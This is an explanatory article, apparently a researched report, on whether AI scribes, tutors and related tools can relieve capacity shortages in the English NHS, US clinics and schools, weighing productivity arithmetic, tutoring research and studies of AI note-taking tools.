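# Can AI relieve capacity limits in health care and education?

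## What does it mean for a health service or a school to be short of capacity?

A health service or a school is short of capacity when the people who depend on it need more care or teaching than its staff, buildings and money can supply. Governments in both rich and poor countries report such shortages, and many now hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will ease them through software that writes up consultations, reads scans, drafts lessons or tutors children. How much AI can help depends on what is in short supply, which is usually several things.

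Suppose a retired woman in England has a worn-out knee, and her general practitioner (GP), the family doctor through whom most people there reach a hospital, has referred her to a surgeon. The National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded system that provides most of the country's care, gives her a right to start non-urgent treatment within 18 weeks of the referral. The national standard is that 92% of cases on the waiting list should have waited no longer than that. At the end of June 2026 the share was 65.8%, and in orthopaedics, the specialty that will treat her knee, it was 60.9%, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026). She has to wait for an appointment at a consultant's clinic, perhaps for a scan, and then for a day when a surgeon, an anaesthetist, an operating theatre and a bed are all free.

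A ten-year-old in a class of thirty who no longer follows how to subtract fractions has a seat, a timetable and a qualified teacher, but no list records that he is waiting for help. He needs a few minutes with an adult who can see where his working goes wrong and explain it another way. If the teacher stopped addressing the whole class and divided an hour's lesson equally, he would get two minutes. Schools that are short of teachers rarely turn children away. Instead, they make classes larger, ask a geography teacher to take physics, or hand homework back with a tick and no comment, so the shortage shows up later and less visibly, in what the pupils have learned.

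### Capacity and the bottleneck

Capacity is the most care or teaching of a given quality that a service can deliver in a period with the staff, space and money it has. A clinic that cuts its appointments from twenty minutes to ten can see twice as many people, but it has doubled its capacity only if the shorter appointments serve them equally well.

Capacity is also a rate, whereas a waiting list is a stock, and people often confuse the two. In the year to June 2026, hospitals in England opened 3.3% more cases per working day than in the year before and closed 2.8% more, yet the waiting list ended the year 1.3% shorter. In June alone they opened about 1.97 million cases and closed about 1.66 million. The list could shrink only because many cases left it without appearing in either count. NHS England calls this balancing figure "unreported removals". Closed cases also include patients who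 declined treatment, patients who died, and patients whose doctors decided against treatment. A falling list is therefore weak evidence that a service has gained capacity, with or without AI.

A bottleneck is the step or resource that limits the output of the whole service, so speeding up the other steps adds no output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an orthopaedic department can assess 60 new patients a week, that half of them need an operation, and that its theatres and beds allow 20 operations. The queue for surgery grows by 10 a week. If software speeds up the clinic's paperwork so that the same doctors can assess 72 patients, 36 will need an operation and the queue will grow by 16 a week. Six more people a week learn that they do not need surgery, but those who do need it get it no sooner.

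The bottleneck varies by specialty. About 2% of the neurology cases that English hospitals closed in June 2026 involved admission for treatment, compared with 30% in orthopaedics, so a tool that shortens consultations has much more scope to help in neurology. Sometimes the limiting resource is outside the hospital. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, reports in its *NHS backlog data analysis* that more than 90% of general and acute beds have been full since September 2021, partly because patients who are well enough to leave have no social care place to go to. When the NHS block-booked private hospitals in 2020, according to the same analysis, it gained buildings and equipment but few extra staff, because both sectors draw largely on the same doctors.

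The boy with the fractions is short of his teacher's attention during the lesson. An hour that software saves the teacher on Sunday evening does not lengthen Monday's lesson. It can help him indirectly, through a better-prepared explanation or a small group the teacher now has the energy to run, but somebody has to arrange that.

### Productivity

A service's capacity rises if it gets more staff, space or money, or if it gets more out of what it has. Productivity, which is output divided by the inputs used to produce it, measures the second. *10-Year Productivity Forecast for the English NHS* (Cook, de Lacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the NHS's outputs are things like GP appointments and hospital procedures, and its inputs are things like staff and equipment. If the same staff and equipment provided 100 appointments last year and 102 this year, productivity has grown by 2%.

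The official productivity measure, from the Office for National Statistics, can miss improvements that AI might bring. It weights each activity by its cost, so moving a procedure to a cheaper setting can register as a fall in output even when patients do just as well. A recent review by the National Statistician recommended changes to correct some of this. Avoiding unnecessary care does not count as a productivity gain, so a triage tool that spared the NHS a million unnecessary appointments would improve the service but might not raise its measured productivity. The version of the measure that the NHS target is expected to follow also makes no adjustment for quality.

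### Two kinds of saving

When a supplier or a minister announces that a tool will save millions of pounds, the figure usually combines two kinds of saving. A cash-releasing saving lets an organisation spend less. A capacity-releasing saving frees staff time but leaves the pay bill unchanged, so its value depends entirely on what people do with that time.

A GP practice with ten doctors might pay an outside firm £30,000 a year to type its letters. If it buys software that does the typing for £12,000 and cancels the contract, it makes a cash-releasing saving of £18,000, which it can spend on something else, such as part of a nurse's salary.

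Suppose the software also saves each of the practice's ten doctors half an hour of note-writing a day. That is five hours a day across the practice, or 1,100 hours over 220 working days. At £60 an hour, this time will be valued in a business case at £66,000 a year, but the practice has no extra money to spend because it still has to employ all ten doctors. They could use the time for twenty more fifteen-minute appointments a day, for slower and more careful consultations, or to finish earlier. It could also be lost between other tasks. Finishing earlier is useful if it stops a tired doctor from resigning, but that benefit would appear years later, and a two-month study would not be long enough to detect it.

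Schools are almost entirely in the second position. If a secondary school with forty teachers saves each of them two hours of marking a week, it frees eighty hours, nominally equal to two full-time posts. But the head cannot cut either post, because every class still needs an adult in the room.

A third outcome is cost shifting, where a saving for one party becomes an expense or extra work for another. Many announced savings involve it. It is already familiar in the NHS, even where no software is involved. The BMA points out that when a hospital has no slot for a referral, the patient still needs care, and the GP has to look after them in the meantime.

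### Who decides how much care and teaching there is

The amount of care or teaching provided is set in one of two broad ways. Under a fixed public budget, a government decides in advance how much to spend, and the service delivers what it can for the money. The English NHS and state schools work largely like this. The 2025 Spending Review set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29, and a state school's income depends mostly on how many pupils it enrols and hardly at all on how much each one learns. When demand exceeds what the budget can cover, people queue or classes grow.

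Much of US health care runs instead on payment per service. A clinic bills an insurer, a public programme or the patient for each visit, test and procedure, so its income rises with the number and complexity of these services. No single authority fixes the total, which depends on what patients seek, what doctors recommend and what insurers agree to pay for. The two systems overlap, since English hospitals receive some of their money per item for planned treatment and some US insurers pay doctors a flat sum per patient, but they differ enough to change the effect of an AI tool.

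Suppose a doctor in each system gets the same scribing software, and it makes room for two more visits a day. In the fixed-budget clinic, the extra patients come from the queue. Spending rises by the price of the software and of any tests and drugs the new visits lead to, all of which must fit within the same budget, and the cost of each visit falls. In the clinic that charges per visit, at a hypothetical $150 a visit and 200 working days a year, the extra visits bring in $60,000 a year, which insurers and patients pay. Spending there can rise even without extra visits, since a fuller note may justify a higher charge for the same visit.

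The incentives reverse for a tool that makes visits unnecessary. An organisation on a fixed budget gains from every appointment it can safely avoid, because it can give the slot to someone else. A clinic that depends on fees loses the fee, so it has little reason to buy the tool unless other paying patients are waiting to fill the slot. A finding that AI raised revenue at a US clinic is therefore not evidence that it would save the NHS money, and in some cases it suggests the opposite.

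### How large the shortages are

The World Health Organization (WHO) projects a global shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, compared with a current workforce of just over 70 million. The WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* reports that the projected shortage fell from 18 million in the 2016 global strategy to 10 million in the 2022 estimate, but that progress has since slowed and the projection has risen again. These estimates are based on need, not on the number of funded vacancies. The 2016 figure was the number of extra doctors, nurses and midwives required for universal health coverage and the United Nations' development goals, mainly in low- and middle-income countries.

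In its *Global Report on Teachers* (2024), UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, estimated a shortage of 44 million primary and secondary teachers by 2030, down from its 2016 estimate of 69 million. The 44 million includes replacements for teachers who leave as well as new posts for growing numbers of pupils, so it can't usefully be compared with the WHO's figure, which is about a quarter as large.

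England's hospital waiting list had 7.37 million cases in August 2026, covering about 6.24 million people, because some are waiting for more than one treatment. The BMA puts the median wait at 12.2 weeks, up from 8 weeks in August 2019, and the number waiting more than a year at about 113,000. The government has promised that by March 2029 it will restore the standard of 92% of patients starting treatment within 18 weeks. *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) reports a projection by the Health Foundation, a research charity, that on recent trends 92% of patients will by then be starting treatment within 35 weeks. Referrals are still rising and now run at 21.7 million a year.

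The government has set the NHS a target of 2% productivity growth a year to close the gap without a matching rise in money. The target appeared in the 2025 Spending Review, and the government's ten-year health plan repeated it for the following three years. The plan also placed what Cook and colleagues call "big bets" on five technologies, including AI. The target is ambitious by past standards, as productivity grew by an average of 0.6% a year between 1995–96 and 2018–19, before the pandemic pushed it down. The fourteen experts whom Cook and colleagues brought together in July 2025 expected, on average, growth of about 1.0% a year over the next decade.

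Higher productivity alone may not shorten the queue. In August 2007 only 57.2% of cases in England had waited less than 18 weeks, a lower share than today. By March 2012 the share was 93.2%. Between 1995–96 and 2010–11, NHS productivity grew by just 0.3% a year, while its inputs grew by 4.5%. Over the next eight years productivity growth rose to 1.3% a year and input growth fell by more than half, and by March 2019 the share within 18 weeks had fallen to 86.3%. The queue lengthened while productivity was growing faster, though two periods prove little about causes and the number of patients also changed.

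### The tools, and how researchers test them

Five kinds of AI tool recur in the evidence. AI scribes, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Scan readers flag signs of disease on X-rays, mammograms and other images. Message and triage tools draft replies to patients, or ask about symptoms and direct people to the right service. Planning and marking aids produce lesson materials and grade or comment on pupils' work. AI tutors give pupils exercises, hints and answers to their questions. Scribes and planning aids take over work around the consultation or lesson, while tutors do part of the teaching.

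Many surveys ask users to estimate how much time they save, but this evidence is weak because people are poor at judging how long they take and because enthusiasts sign up first. Most of the stronger evidence comes from two other designs. In the first, the randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool. If researchers toss a coin for each of 200 doctors, the two groups should differ only by chance in age, speed, enthusiasm and everything else, so any later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the tool. But trials tend to be short, and they recruit people willing to take part.

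Hospitals often introduce software without randomly assigning who gets it. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among users with the change among non-users. Suppose doctors who started using an AI scribe went from 14.0 to 14.8 visits a day, while their colleagues without it went from 13.0 to 13.5. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase of 0.8 visits to the scribe. But visits also rose by 0.5 among the doctors without it, perhaps because of a busy winter, so the estimated effect of the scribe is the remaining 0.3. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which no one can fully check. That assumption fails if, say, the doctors who asked for a scribe were already planning to expand their clinics.

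In education the outcome is usually a test score, and researchers express gains in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely pupils' scores spread. A gain of 0.1 SD is small for a school programme and would move a pupil who scores above 50% of pupils to above about 54%. A gain of 0.3 SD is large and would move the same pupil to above about 62%.

Both designs are best at measuring what happens to the people in the study during the months it lasts. A trial of 200 doctors can show that they finish their notes sooner, and even that they see more patients, but not whether a national waiting list gets shorter, because the extra patients may only join another queue for surgery.

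## Is time scarce because of cost rather than knowledge?

The case for AI in clinics and classrooms usually starts from the claim that doctors and teachers already know most of what works, but that providing it to everyone who would benefit takes more professional hours than governments, insurers or families pay for. On this view, cheaper time would help more than new discoveries about medicine or teaching. AI can therefore ease the shortage, because software can do some of a professional's work for much less than a professional's wage. Each step of this argument needs its own evidence. Even if known care goes undelivered for lack of hours, making those hours cheaper may not get it delivered.

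In *The Dangers of 'Long COVID Learning Loss' and How to Fix It*, a Newsweek commentary, Bhatt, Ludwig and Grossman argued that tutoring was a proven way to help American pupils who had fallen behind during the pandemic. The remaining challenge, they wrote, was "not pedagogical but rather economic": how to offer tutoring at a price that public schools could afford. A similar argument was made earlier about medicine.

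### Effective care that patients do not get

Woolf and Johnson (2005), in *The Break-Even Point*, compared saving lives by inventing better drugs with saving them by getting existing drugs to everyone who should have them. Aspirin prevents 23% of further strokes in people who have already had one, so giving it to 100,000 patients who would otherwise have another stroke would prevent 23,000 strokes. At the time, only 58% of eligible patients received aspirin or a similar drug, which reduced the number prevented to 13,340. A new drug would have to prevent 0.23 ÷ 0.58, or about 40%, of strokes to do as much good without reaching more patients. That is 74% better than aspirin, but the newer drugs tested in large trials were 10% to 12% better.

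The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of better delivery because it assumes that patients who go without aspirin have the same risk as those who get it. If doctors already prescribe it to the patients at highest risk, reaching the rest prevents fewer strokes. Woolf and Johnson acknowledged this, but the gap is large enough to remain even if the estimated benefit is reduced considerably.

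But their evidence does not show that lack of time was the cause. Doctors also forget, patients do not come forward, and some 45 million Americans then had no health insurance. In one trial they described, researchers put a red notice on the front of heart patients' charts, setting out the current guidelines and what needed to change. Doctors started or increased cholesterol-lowering drugs for 94% of these patients, compared with 10% of patients without the notice. The notice gave doctors no extra time, so in that setting they had mostly lacked a prompt.

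The best-known estimate of the hours needed comes from Porter, Boyd and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*. They calculated that a US primary care doctor, the counterpart of a British GP, would need 26.7 hours each working day to give 2,500 adults all the care that guidelines recommend.

The study simulated 1,000 lists of 2,500 patients drawn from the 5,856 adults in a national health survey, with weights that made each list resemble the US population. It used each person's age, sex and illnesses to determine which preventive services applied, then multiplied the minutes each service takes by the number of times a year it is due. For chronic disease, it counted the yearly visits needed for the ten most common conditions, depending on whether the patient had the disease under control, and allowed ten minutes per visit for each condition. For acute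 care, it used national averages of 637 visits a year per 1,000 adults, at about 21 minutes each, which comes to roughly 557 hours a year, or 2.2 hours a working day, for a list of 2,500. It took the time for notes and messages from earlier studies of how doctors spend their day.

Porter and colleagues then repeated the calculation for a practice in which dietitians, counsellors, nurses and medical assistants do all the preventive work their professional rules allow and share the rest.

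| Work | Doctor alone (hours a day) | Doctor in a team (hours a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Chronic disease | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Acute care | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Notes and messages | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 26.7 | 9.3 |

Sharing the work with a team saves the doctor 17.4 hours a day, of which 10.8 are counselling on matters such as weight, diet, alcohol and smoking. The practice still has to pay someone to do this counselling, though at a lower hourly rate than a doctor's, and in the United States it often cannot recover the money. Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, pays for a dietitian's advice only if the patient has diabetes, kidney disease or a kidney transplant, although guidelines recommend such advice for many others. The cost argument fits well here, because clinicians know what care to give and a cheaper professional could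 give it, but insurance often does not cover it.

The exact figures are less certain. Porter and colleagues found little data on how much chronic and acute care a team can take over, so they assumed half. On their most favourable assumptions, which include a list of only 1,500 patients, the doctor needs 4.5 hours a day. With 3,000 patients and no team, the doctor needs 32.0 hours. Even with 1,500 patients, a doctor working alone would need 16 hours. *Family Physicians as Team Leaders* (Yarnall, Østbye and colleagues, 2009) had already put the requirement for 2,500 patients at 21.7 hours. No plausible adjustment fits the recommended care into the working day of a doctor without a team.

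A more serious doubt is whether all the recommended care is worth a doctor's time. Weight-loss counselling alone takes 4.1 of the 26.7 hours, because it needs twelve or more sessions a year to show a benefit, while cervical cancer screening takes nine minutes. Johansson, Guyatt and Montori (2023), in *Guidelines should consider clinicians’ time needed to treat*, object that guideline panels rarely count the hours their recommendations require. By their unpublished estimate, the lifestyle advice recommended by NICE, Britain's guideline body, may need more doctors and nurses than the country has. If panels did count the hours, they might drop some recommendations, and the measured shortage would shrink without any new staff or software. Trials can show that a service works, but they seldom show whether it is a better use of a doctor's next ten minutes than the alternatives. Cheaper time would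 make this gap in knowledge less pressing but would not close it.

### The "two sigma" claim for tutoring

In education, the claim that schools know what works but cannot afford it goes back to *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984). Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist, reported experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils to an ordinary class of about thirty, to a class that also had regular tests and help with whatever the tests showed pupils had missed, or to a good tutor who taught one to three pupils at a time. After three weeks of lessons on probability or map-making, the average tutored pupil was about two standard deviations (the "2 sigma" of the title) above the average in the ordinary class, ahead of 98% of its pupils. Bloom concluded that most children could learn at this level, but that one-to-one tutoring was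 "too costly for most societies to bear on a large scale".

Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, re-examined the two dissertations in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024). He found that the experiments were well designed and the gains real, but that much of the effect came from things other than tutoring. The experiments tested only topics that were new to the pupils, and large gains are easier to produce when everyone starts from zero. Tutored pupils also took extra quizzes, had their mistakes corrected and retook the quizzes, which gave them about an hour more teaching a week. Pupils who had the quizzes and corrections without a tutor gained about 1.1 SD, which leaves roughly 0.9 SD for the tutoring.

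Even 0.9 SD depends on the narrow test. Two years before Bloom's essay, a review of 65 tutoring studies found an average gain of 0.84 SD on tests that the researchers wrote themselves and 0.27 SD on broader standardised tests. Later reviews have found averages much closer to the lower figure. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, a 2020 working paper by Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, reviewed 96 studies and found an average of 0.37 SD, and none of them reached two sigma. The published version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (2024), lowered the average to 0.29 SD.

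The gains also shrink as programmes grow. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.42 standard deviations (SD). Among US programmes assessed with independent standardised tests, the average was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. A gain of 0.16 SD moves the median pupil above about 56% of pupils. Large programmes tend to put more pupils with each tutor, give them less tutoring and run less smoothly. They may also reach pupils who benefit less. Part of the decline may be statistical, because small studies often recruit similar pupils, whose scores vary less, so the same improvement equals more standard deviations.

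Tutoring works, though far less well than Bloom's figure suggests, and researchers still don't fully know how to keep it effective across a whole school system. Bloom was closer to right about cost. Saga Education's programme, which tutored Chicago pupils in pairs every school day, raised maths scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD and cost $3,500 to $4,300 per pupil per year. At that rate, tutoring a class of thirty in one subject would cost at least $105,000 a year.

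If cost were the only obstacle, cheaper tutoring should let schools provide as much of it as pupils need. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of something close to this. In 2023–24, researchers randomly assigned 17,330 pupils in eight US school systems to intensive tutoring at about $2,000 per pupil, a cheaper version at about $1,200, or their usual lessons. Most of the cheaper programmes combined larger groups with practice on educational software. Pupils who took part gained only 0.06 to 0.09 SD, and the cheaper version did at least as well as the more expensive one.

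Pupils gained about as much per minute as in the earlier Saga trials, but they got far fewer minutes, between 631 and 2,287 over the year depending on the site, compared with 2,030 to 4,940 in those trials. Price may explain part of this, because most of the school systems had planned for less tutoring. But they fell short even of their own plans, and school staff described too many competing demands on the school day. Many districts had earlier offered tutoring after school or in the summer, but only a small share of the pupils who needed it took part. Tutoring takes up the pupil's time as well as the tutor's, and cheaper tutors would not change that.

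### Speeding up a professional, or replacing one

AI could make professional time cheaper by helping a doctor or teacher work faster, as when an AI scribe drafts a note and the doctor corrects it. It could also replace the professional for a whole task, as when a pupil practises fractions with a program without a teacher.

The calculation by Porter and colleagues shows that the time saved depends heavily on which tasks software takes over. If software wrote every note and dealt with every message without any help, it would remove 3.2 of the 26.7 hours, and the doctor would still need 23.5. Software that took over the counselling would remove more than ten hours. But the benefits of counselling come from long programmes of repeated sessions, so patients would have to stay with the software for just as long and gain as much from it.

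Schools had tried replacing some tutoring with software before the current generation of AI. *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?* (Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a Saga programme in which four pupils shared a tutor and spent every other day on a learning platform instead. It cost about 30% less per pupil than Saga's original tutoring in pairs and raised maths scores by almost as much, 0.23 SD. A fully automatic tutor could be much cheaper still. Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, cost $99 a year in 2024, less than a tenth of the price of the $1,200 programmes. Whether pupils learn as much from such a tutor is a separate question.

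Replacing a professional's work with AI saves all the time that work took only when nobody has to check the result. If a doctor must read and sign each reply that AI drafts to a patient, the software has only made the doctor faster, however much of the text it wrote, and each reply still takes at least as long as the check. Many products that suppliers describe as automation work this way, often for good safety reasons.

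### How much more a faster professional can do

Simple algebra puts a limit on what speeding up can achieve. Let *f* be the share of a doctor's working time that a tool frees:

*f* = the task's share of working time × the cut in the time the task takes × the share of cases in which the doctor uses the tool

Let *c* be the share of the freed time that the doctor gives to more patients. If she used to see *N* patients in a day, she can now see the same *N* in 1 − *f* of the day, so each patient takes (1 − *f*)/*N*. She has *f·c* of a day to spend on extra patients, which is room for *N·f·c*/(1 − *f*) of them. As a proportion of the original number, then:

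extra output = *f·c*/(1 − *f*)

Suppose writing notes takes 30% of a doctor's time. In an optimistic case, a tool halves that work and she uses it for every patient. In a cautious case, it cuts the work by 20% and she uses it for three patients in ten.

| | Optimistic case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working time freed (*f*) | 30% × 50% × 100% = 0.15 | 30% × 20% × 30% = 0.018 |
| Extra output if all freed time goes to patients (*c* = 1) | 17.6% | 1.8% |
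| Extra output if a quarter of it does (*c* = 0.25) | 4.4% | 0.5% |

For a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, these results range from three or four more patients every day to one more every eleven days. Both tools are for note-writing, and a supplier could truthfully say that either one speeds it up.

Because the terms multiply, one low value lowers the whole result. If the doctor in the cautious case used the tool for every patient, *f* would rise to 0.06 and the extra output to as much as 6.4%, even if the software did not improve. A low *c* does not shorten a queue, though it is not necessarily a waste.

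The formula counts only net savings, so any minutes the doctor spends correcting the tool's mistakes must be subtracted from the time saved. It also assumes that the extra patients are no more complicated than the existing ones, that the quality of care stays the same, and that the freed time comes in usable blocks. Three minutes saved after each of twenty consultations add up to an hour, but the clinic can use that hour to see extra patients only if it changes the appointment schedule.

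The formula's most important assumption is that the doctor's time is the bottleneck. In the orthopaedic department that can do only 20 operations a week, the 17.6% increase in the optimistic case would consist of extra clinic patients, and those who needed surgery would join the queue for it. The assumption fails differently in schools, where the timetable fixes the number of classes. A teacher who spends less time marking does not take on more pupils, so the freed time can raise a school's output only by improving what the same pupils learn.

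## Do AI note-taking tools save clinicians time, and do more patients get seen?

In most studies, AI scribes save clinicians 40 to 75 seconds of note-writing per patient. Little of that time goes to extra appointments. At five American academic medical centres, clinicians with access to a scribe saw about one more patient every two weeks than they otherwise would have. Other studies report output gains of 13% or even 20%. Much of the difference comes from how often clinicians used the tool, how long their notes took before they had it, and what the researchers counted as output.

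### From the recording to the signed note

The doctor tells the patient that software will be listening, starts recording on a phone or the clinic computer, and holds the consultation as usual. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then rewrites the transcript as a clinical note, with the patient's history, the examination findings and the plan under separate headings. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it into the patient's record.

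*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes the safeguards in Abridge, an AI scribe that more than 150 American health systems use. The doctor sees the draft note next to the transcript and can highlight any phrase to find the words it came from. A separate model compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites statements that the conversation does not support. In Abridge's own tests, this model caught 97% of invented statements. The speech recognition picked up 97% of medical terms, although its transcripts contained about one error for every eight words.

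An AI scribe can only record what is said aloud, and doctors often examine patients in silence. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Great Ormond Street Hospital, 2026) evaluated a scribe called Tortus at eight NHS organisations in London. One clinician described having to announce each movement of a patient's leg. Others found that the tool often left out "negatives", such as the absence of weight loss, which help the next doctor to rule out serious disease. Made-up content, including false diagnoses, was rare but a persistent worry. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) followed twelve GPs in the Netherlands. Most said they had to review and adjust nearly every summary, and almost all had to type up the physical examination themselves.

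How closely a doctor reads the draft affects both the time saved and the safety of the record. In the hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied, doctors who accepted a draft left 80% to 90% of its text unchanged, and they kept more of the drafts as they gained experience. Aslim and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors had learned to work with the tool, but the figures would be the same if doctors had started reading the drafts less carefully.

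### How much time scribes save

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles ran one of the few randomised trials of AI scribes. They assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a rival, Nabla, or to no scribe, for two months from November 2024. According to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), physicians with Nabla cut their time in notes by 9.5% compared with the group without a scribe. Physicians with DAX Copilot cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. The margins of error for the two products overlap, so the trial is weak evidence that Nabla is better.

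Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of their visits and DAX Copilot in 33.5%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that about 15% of physicians with access to a scribe never used it. The trial averaged its results over all visits, including the majority in which physicians wrote notes without the tool. If all of Nabla's time saving came from the visits in which physicians used it, it cut note-writing time in those visits by about a third (9.5% ÷ 29.5%). This estimate is rough because physicians probably chose to use the tool in visits that suited it.

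A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger saving of 30 minutes a day per clinician, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Researchers randomly divided 66 clinicians into three groups of 22, which started using Abridge at different times between August 2024 and March 2025, and compared those using it with those still waiting. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues' *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026) reports that American physicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care. Nabla's 9.5% saving would take about 13 minutes off that.

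Most studies measure time from the record system's logs, which can overstate note-writing when a doctor leaves a note open while doing something else. Two small studies used observers in the consulting room instead. Van Linschoten and colleagues timed 535 consultations, with each GP working for two days without an AI scribe and then two days with one. With the scribe, GPs spent 42.7 seconds less on notes per consultation. Consultations were also about a minute shorter, but the margin of error ran from 132 seconds shorter to one second longer, so the study was too small to show whether their length had changed.

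In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) observed nine clinicians in 169 consultations at Singapore General Hospital, which had built its own scribe on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The researchers chose experienced users because they were most likely to benefit. Note-writing time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but total time per patient, including preparation and finishing the note, fell only from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

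In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians saw simulated patients, and an AI scribe cut the time they spent on notes by 69%, but the consultations were not significantly shorter. Doctors do much of their typing while something else is happening, so a scribe frees their attention more than their time. For example, a few of the Dutch GPs used to write notes while patients undressed for an examination, and with a scribe they just waited.

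*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest tools in this group of studies. The researchers analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department between February 2025 and March 2026, during which 100 physicians could use the AI scribe DAX Copilot whenever they liked. Physicians spent 72.6 seconds (28%) less per patient writing notes during the shift when they used the scribe. They tended to use it for younger and less seriously ill patients, so the researchers adjusted for age, urgency and the number of diagnoses. The researchers also found little difference in the time spent on tasks that a scribe should not affect, such as entering orders and answering messages, which suggests that easier patients do not explain the time difference in note-writing.

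Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that a physician who used the scribe for all twenty patients in an eight-hour shift would save 24 minutes. But physicians used it for only 18% of patients, which reduces the saving to four to five minutes a shift. Time spent writing notes after the shift also rose by 9 seconds per patient. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes an earlier comparison of 99 clinicians using DAX. It found a saving of about 46 seconds per patient but a significant increase in after-hours work on the record, so some of the work had probably moved to the evening.

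Clinicians report larger effects. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 80% of the 141 who used a scribe said it reduced the time they spent on notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* compared clinicians' reports with logs in one American medical group. Most clinicians there reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but the logs showed that the heaviest users spent an average of 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes.

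The pooled results are also uncertain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review that includes 13 studies of AI scribes, reports that documentation time fell by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. The margin of error runs from a fall of 1.10 to a rise of 0.61, so the tools could greatly reduce documentation time or clearly increase it. The individual studies lean towards a modest saving, but a hospital cannot assume it will get one.

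### Whether more patients get seen

Studies have to count patients as well as minutes to show whether saved time leads to more care. Rotenstein and colleagues measured both for 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, including Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The centres introduced AI scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare the 1,809 clinicians who got access with the 6,772 who did not.

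For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians with access to AI note-taking tools spent 16.0 fewer minutes (10%) on notes and 13.4 fewer minutes (3%) in the record system as a whole. The difference suggests that they spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, such as test results and patients' messages. Work on the record outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance. Clinicians with access also had 0.49 more visits a week, an increase of 1.7%.

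That increase is relative to colleagues without a scribe. Average weekly visits fell in both groups over the study, from 28.2 to 26.8 among clinicians who got a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the rest, so the scribe seems to have made the fall smaller.

The clinicians who saved the most time did not add the most visits. Those in primary care spent 25.0 fewer minutes in the record system, compared with 9.9 fewer in medical specialties such as cardiology. Yet primary care clinicians added only 0.18 visits a week, which could be chance, while the specialists added 0.67. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants added nearly two visits a week, but fully qualified physicians added only 0.24, which could also be chance. None of the five centres required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. Any extra visits probably had to fit into existing gaps in the schedule, and a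 busy primary care clinic may have few of those.

Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits did better, with 27.3 fewer minutes on notes and one more visit a week. Only 32% of those with access used it that much. Clinicians chose how much to use it, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of clinician who uses it often.

Another study, at UCSF, compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, using nearly 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. Adopters saw 0.80 more patients a week, an increase of 2.8%. They also generated 1.81 more relative value units a week, an increase of 5.8%. American insurers use these units, which give more weight to more complex services, to measure a physician's billed output. In percentage terms, the units grew about twice as much as visits, so the average visit must have counted for more. A Jay Holmgren,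 the lead author, says it is still unclear whether physicians delivered more services or recorded the same services differently. UCSF is one of the five centres in the larger study, so the two results are not fully independent.

The largest estimate comes from Aslim and colleagues, who followed 1,868 physicians in an American network of six hospitals as they got access to Abridge at different times between May 2024 and November 2025. They report that access raised a physician's monthly output by about 20%. This is also billed output, measured in work relative value units (wRVUs). A short, simple office visit counts for 1.30 wRVUs and a long, complex one for 2.80.

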